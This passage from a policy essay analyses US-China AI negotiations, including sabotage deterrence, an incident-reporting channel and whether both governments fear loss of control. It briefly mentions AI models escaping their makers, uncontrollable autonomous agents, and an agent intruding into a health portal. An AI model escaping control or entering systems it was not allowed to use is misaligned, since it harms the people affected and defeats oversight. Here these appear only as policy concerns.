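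The threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose finishing the project is worth 10 to state A, and losing it to sabotage is worth −4. A will go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 10/14, or about 71%. If B has an 80% chance of noticing the project in time and an 80% chance of stopping it once noticed, its chance of successful sabotage is 64%, so A is not deterred.

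B may also attack a harmless project. Suppose B would lose 10 units if A succeeded, while sabotage works 80% of the time and leads to retaliation in which B loses 3 units. B then expects to gain by attacking whenever it thinks the chance that A is about to succeed is above 37.5%. At 40% it would attack, despite a 60% chance that A was not about to succeed.

This approach needs no inspectors or signed agreement, but it requires more knowledge than any other, because each side must know where the other's projects are and how close they are to success. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Los Angeles Times that some Americans wonder whether China's stated focus on practical uses of AI hides a secret program "in the mountains somewhere". A government with that doubt can't be confident of stopping its rival in time. The threat of sabotage deters only if each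 side leaves its most valuable projects exposed, unlike missile submarines, which deter because they stay hidden.

Sabotage would also make the incident channel less useful. If each government knew the other was preparing covert attacks on its data centers, neither would readily believe that a damaging intrusion was an accident.

**What each approach requires rivals to know**

| Approach | What each side must know about the other | What it can keep hidden |
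|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | which accidents threaten it, and who sent the warning | its models and most of its logs |
| Exchange of safety methods | how the other tests its models | the models and the test results |
| Limit on development | its chips and how much computing it has used | code and data, if confidential checks work |
| Deterrence by sabotage | where its leading projects are and how close they are to success | its own means of attack |

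### Would talks only help the side that is behind?

Sceptics in Washington expect China to use talks to catch up. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva meeting, doubts China's claim that it is uninterested in general-purpose AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, many in Washington believe that China gained concessions in earlier trade and cybersecurity negotiations by presenting itself as the weaker party. The White House has also accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an "industrial" scale by training their own systems on the models' answers. China says this is ordinary industry practice.

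Chinese commentators have the opposite suspicion. Asia Times reports that before the September summit they were saying Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead. The two suspicions cannot both be right about the same agreement, and which side gains depends on its terms. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead. A freeze that stopped both countries where they are would preserve that lead, while a common ceiling at the present American level would let Chinese developers catch up in eight months. The sceptics have a good case against the ceiling, but China would have an equally good case against the freeze. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to reject the American freeze proposal of 1964.

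Their case is much weaker against the incident channel. A warning that an agent has entered a health portal reveals something about one failure but almost nothing about how to build a better model. Chan even thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve the talks.

### Do both sides fear the same thing?

Whether a shared danger leads rivals to cooperate can depend on how likely each thinks it is. In the race described in the first section, a state gains 1 by racing against a rival that holds back. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a disaster, whichever of them caused it. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 5% expects to lose 0.5 by racing alone, which is less than the gain, so it still races. A government that puts the chance at 15% expects to lose 1.5, so it would rather hold back if its rival does. To cooperate, the two need not agree on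 a figure, but with these payoffs both must put it above 10%, and each must believe that the other does.

The two governments must also fear the same kind of disaster. A government that fears terrorists will obtain a powerful model can guard its own models and keep building better ones, so this fear gives it no reason to slow down. Fear that a model will escape its makers does give it a reason, because it then has to worry about its own success as much as its rival's.

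American statements mostly concern the first kind. In May, Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors. By late September his list of subjects for the talks also included autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump is less worried. At Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. He also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should regulate its own companies, and on September 29 he had already rejected governing AI jointly with Xi.

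Chinese statements have moved the other way since Geneva. At the White House in September, Xi said AI's development must be "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times. A week later the Yuyuan Tantian account quoted Chinese negotiators as wanting to define which model behavior counts as a serious loss of control, and it discussed what the two governments should do if a model escaped. When American officials raised this danger in 2024, their Chinese counterparts changed the subject. By autumn 2026 it was near the top of the Chinese agenda, while the American president was saying that AI was almost entirely good.

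These statements are weak evidence of what either side believes. China has reason to stress the danger whether or not it believes in it, since a slower race would help the country that is behind. Trump has reason to play it down while his country leads. Even sincere fear would not necessarily bring the two governments together, because someone who thinks the rival's AI is the main danger may still want to race. Bessent, for example, argues that an American lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

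The two governments' actions at home would be better evidence. The channel needs both countries to have laws that force companies to report their accidents promptly, and such a law is a sacrifice for a government that wants its companies to move fast. Warning the other country about a breach it had not noticed is also a sacrifice, and neither government has much reason to do it unless it fears another accident more than it minds admitting to the last one.
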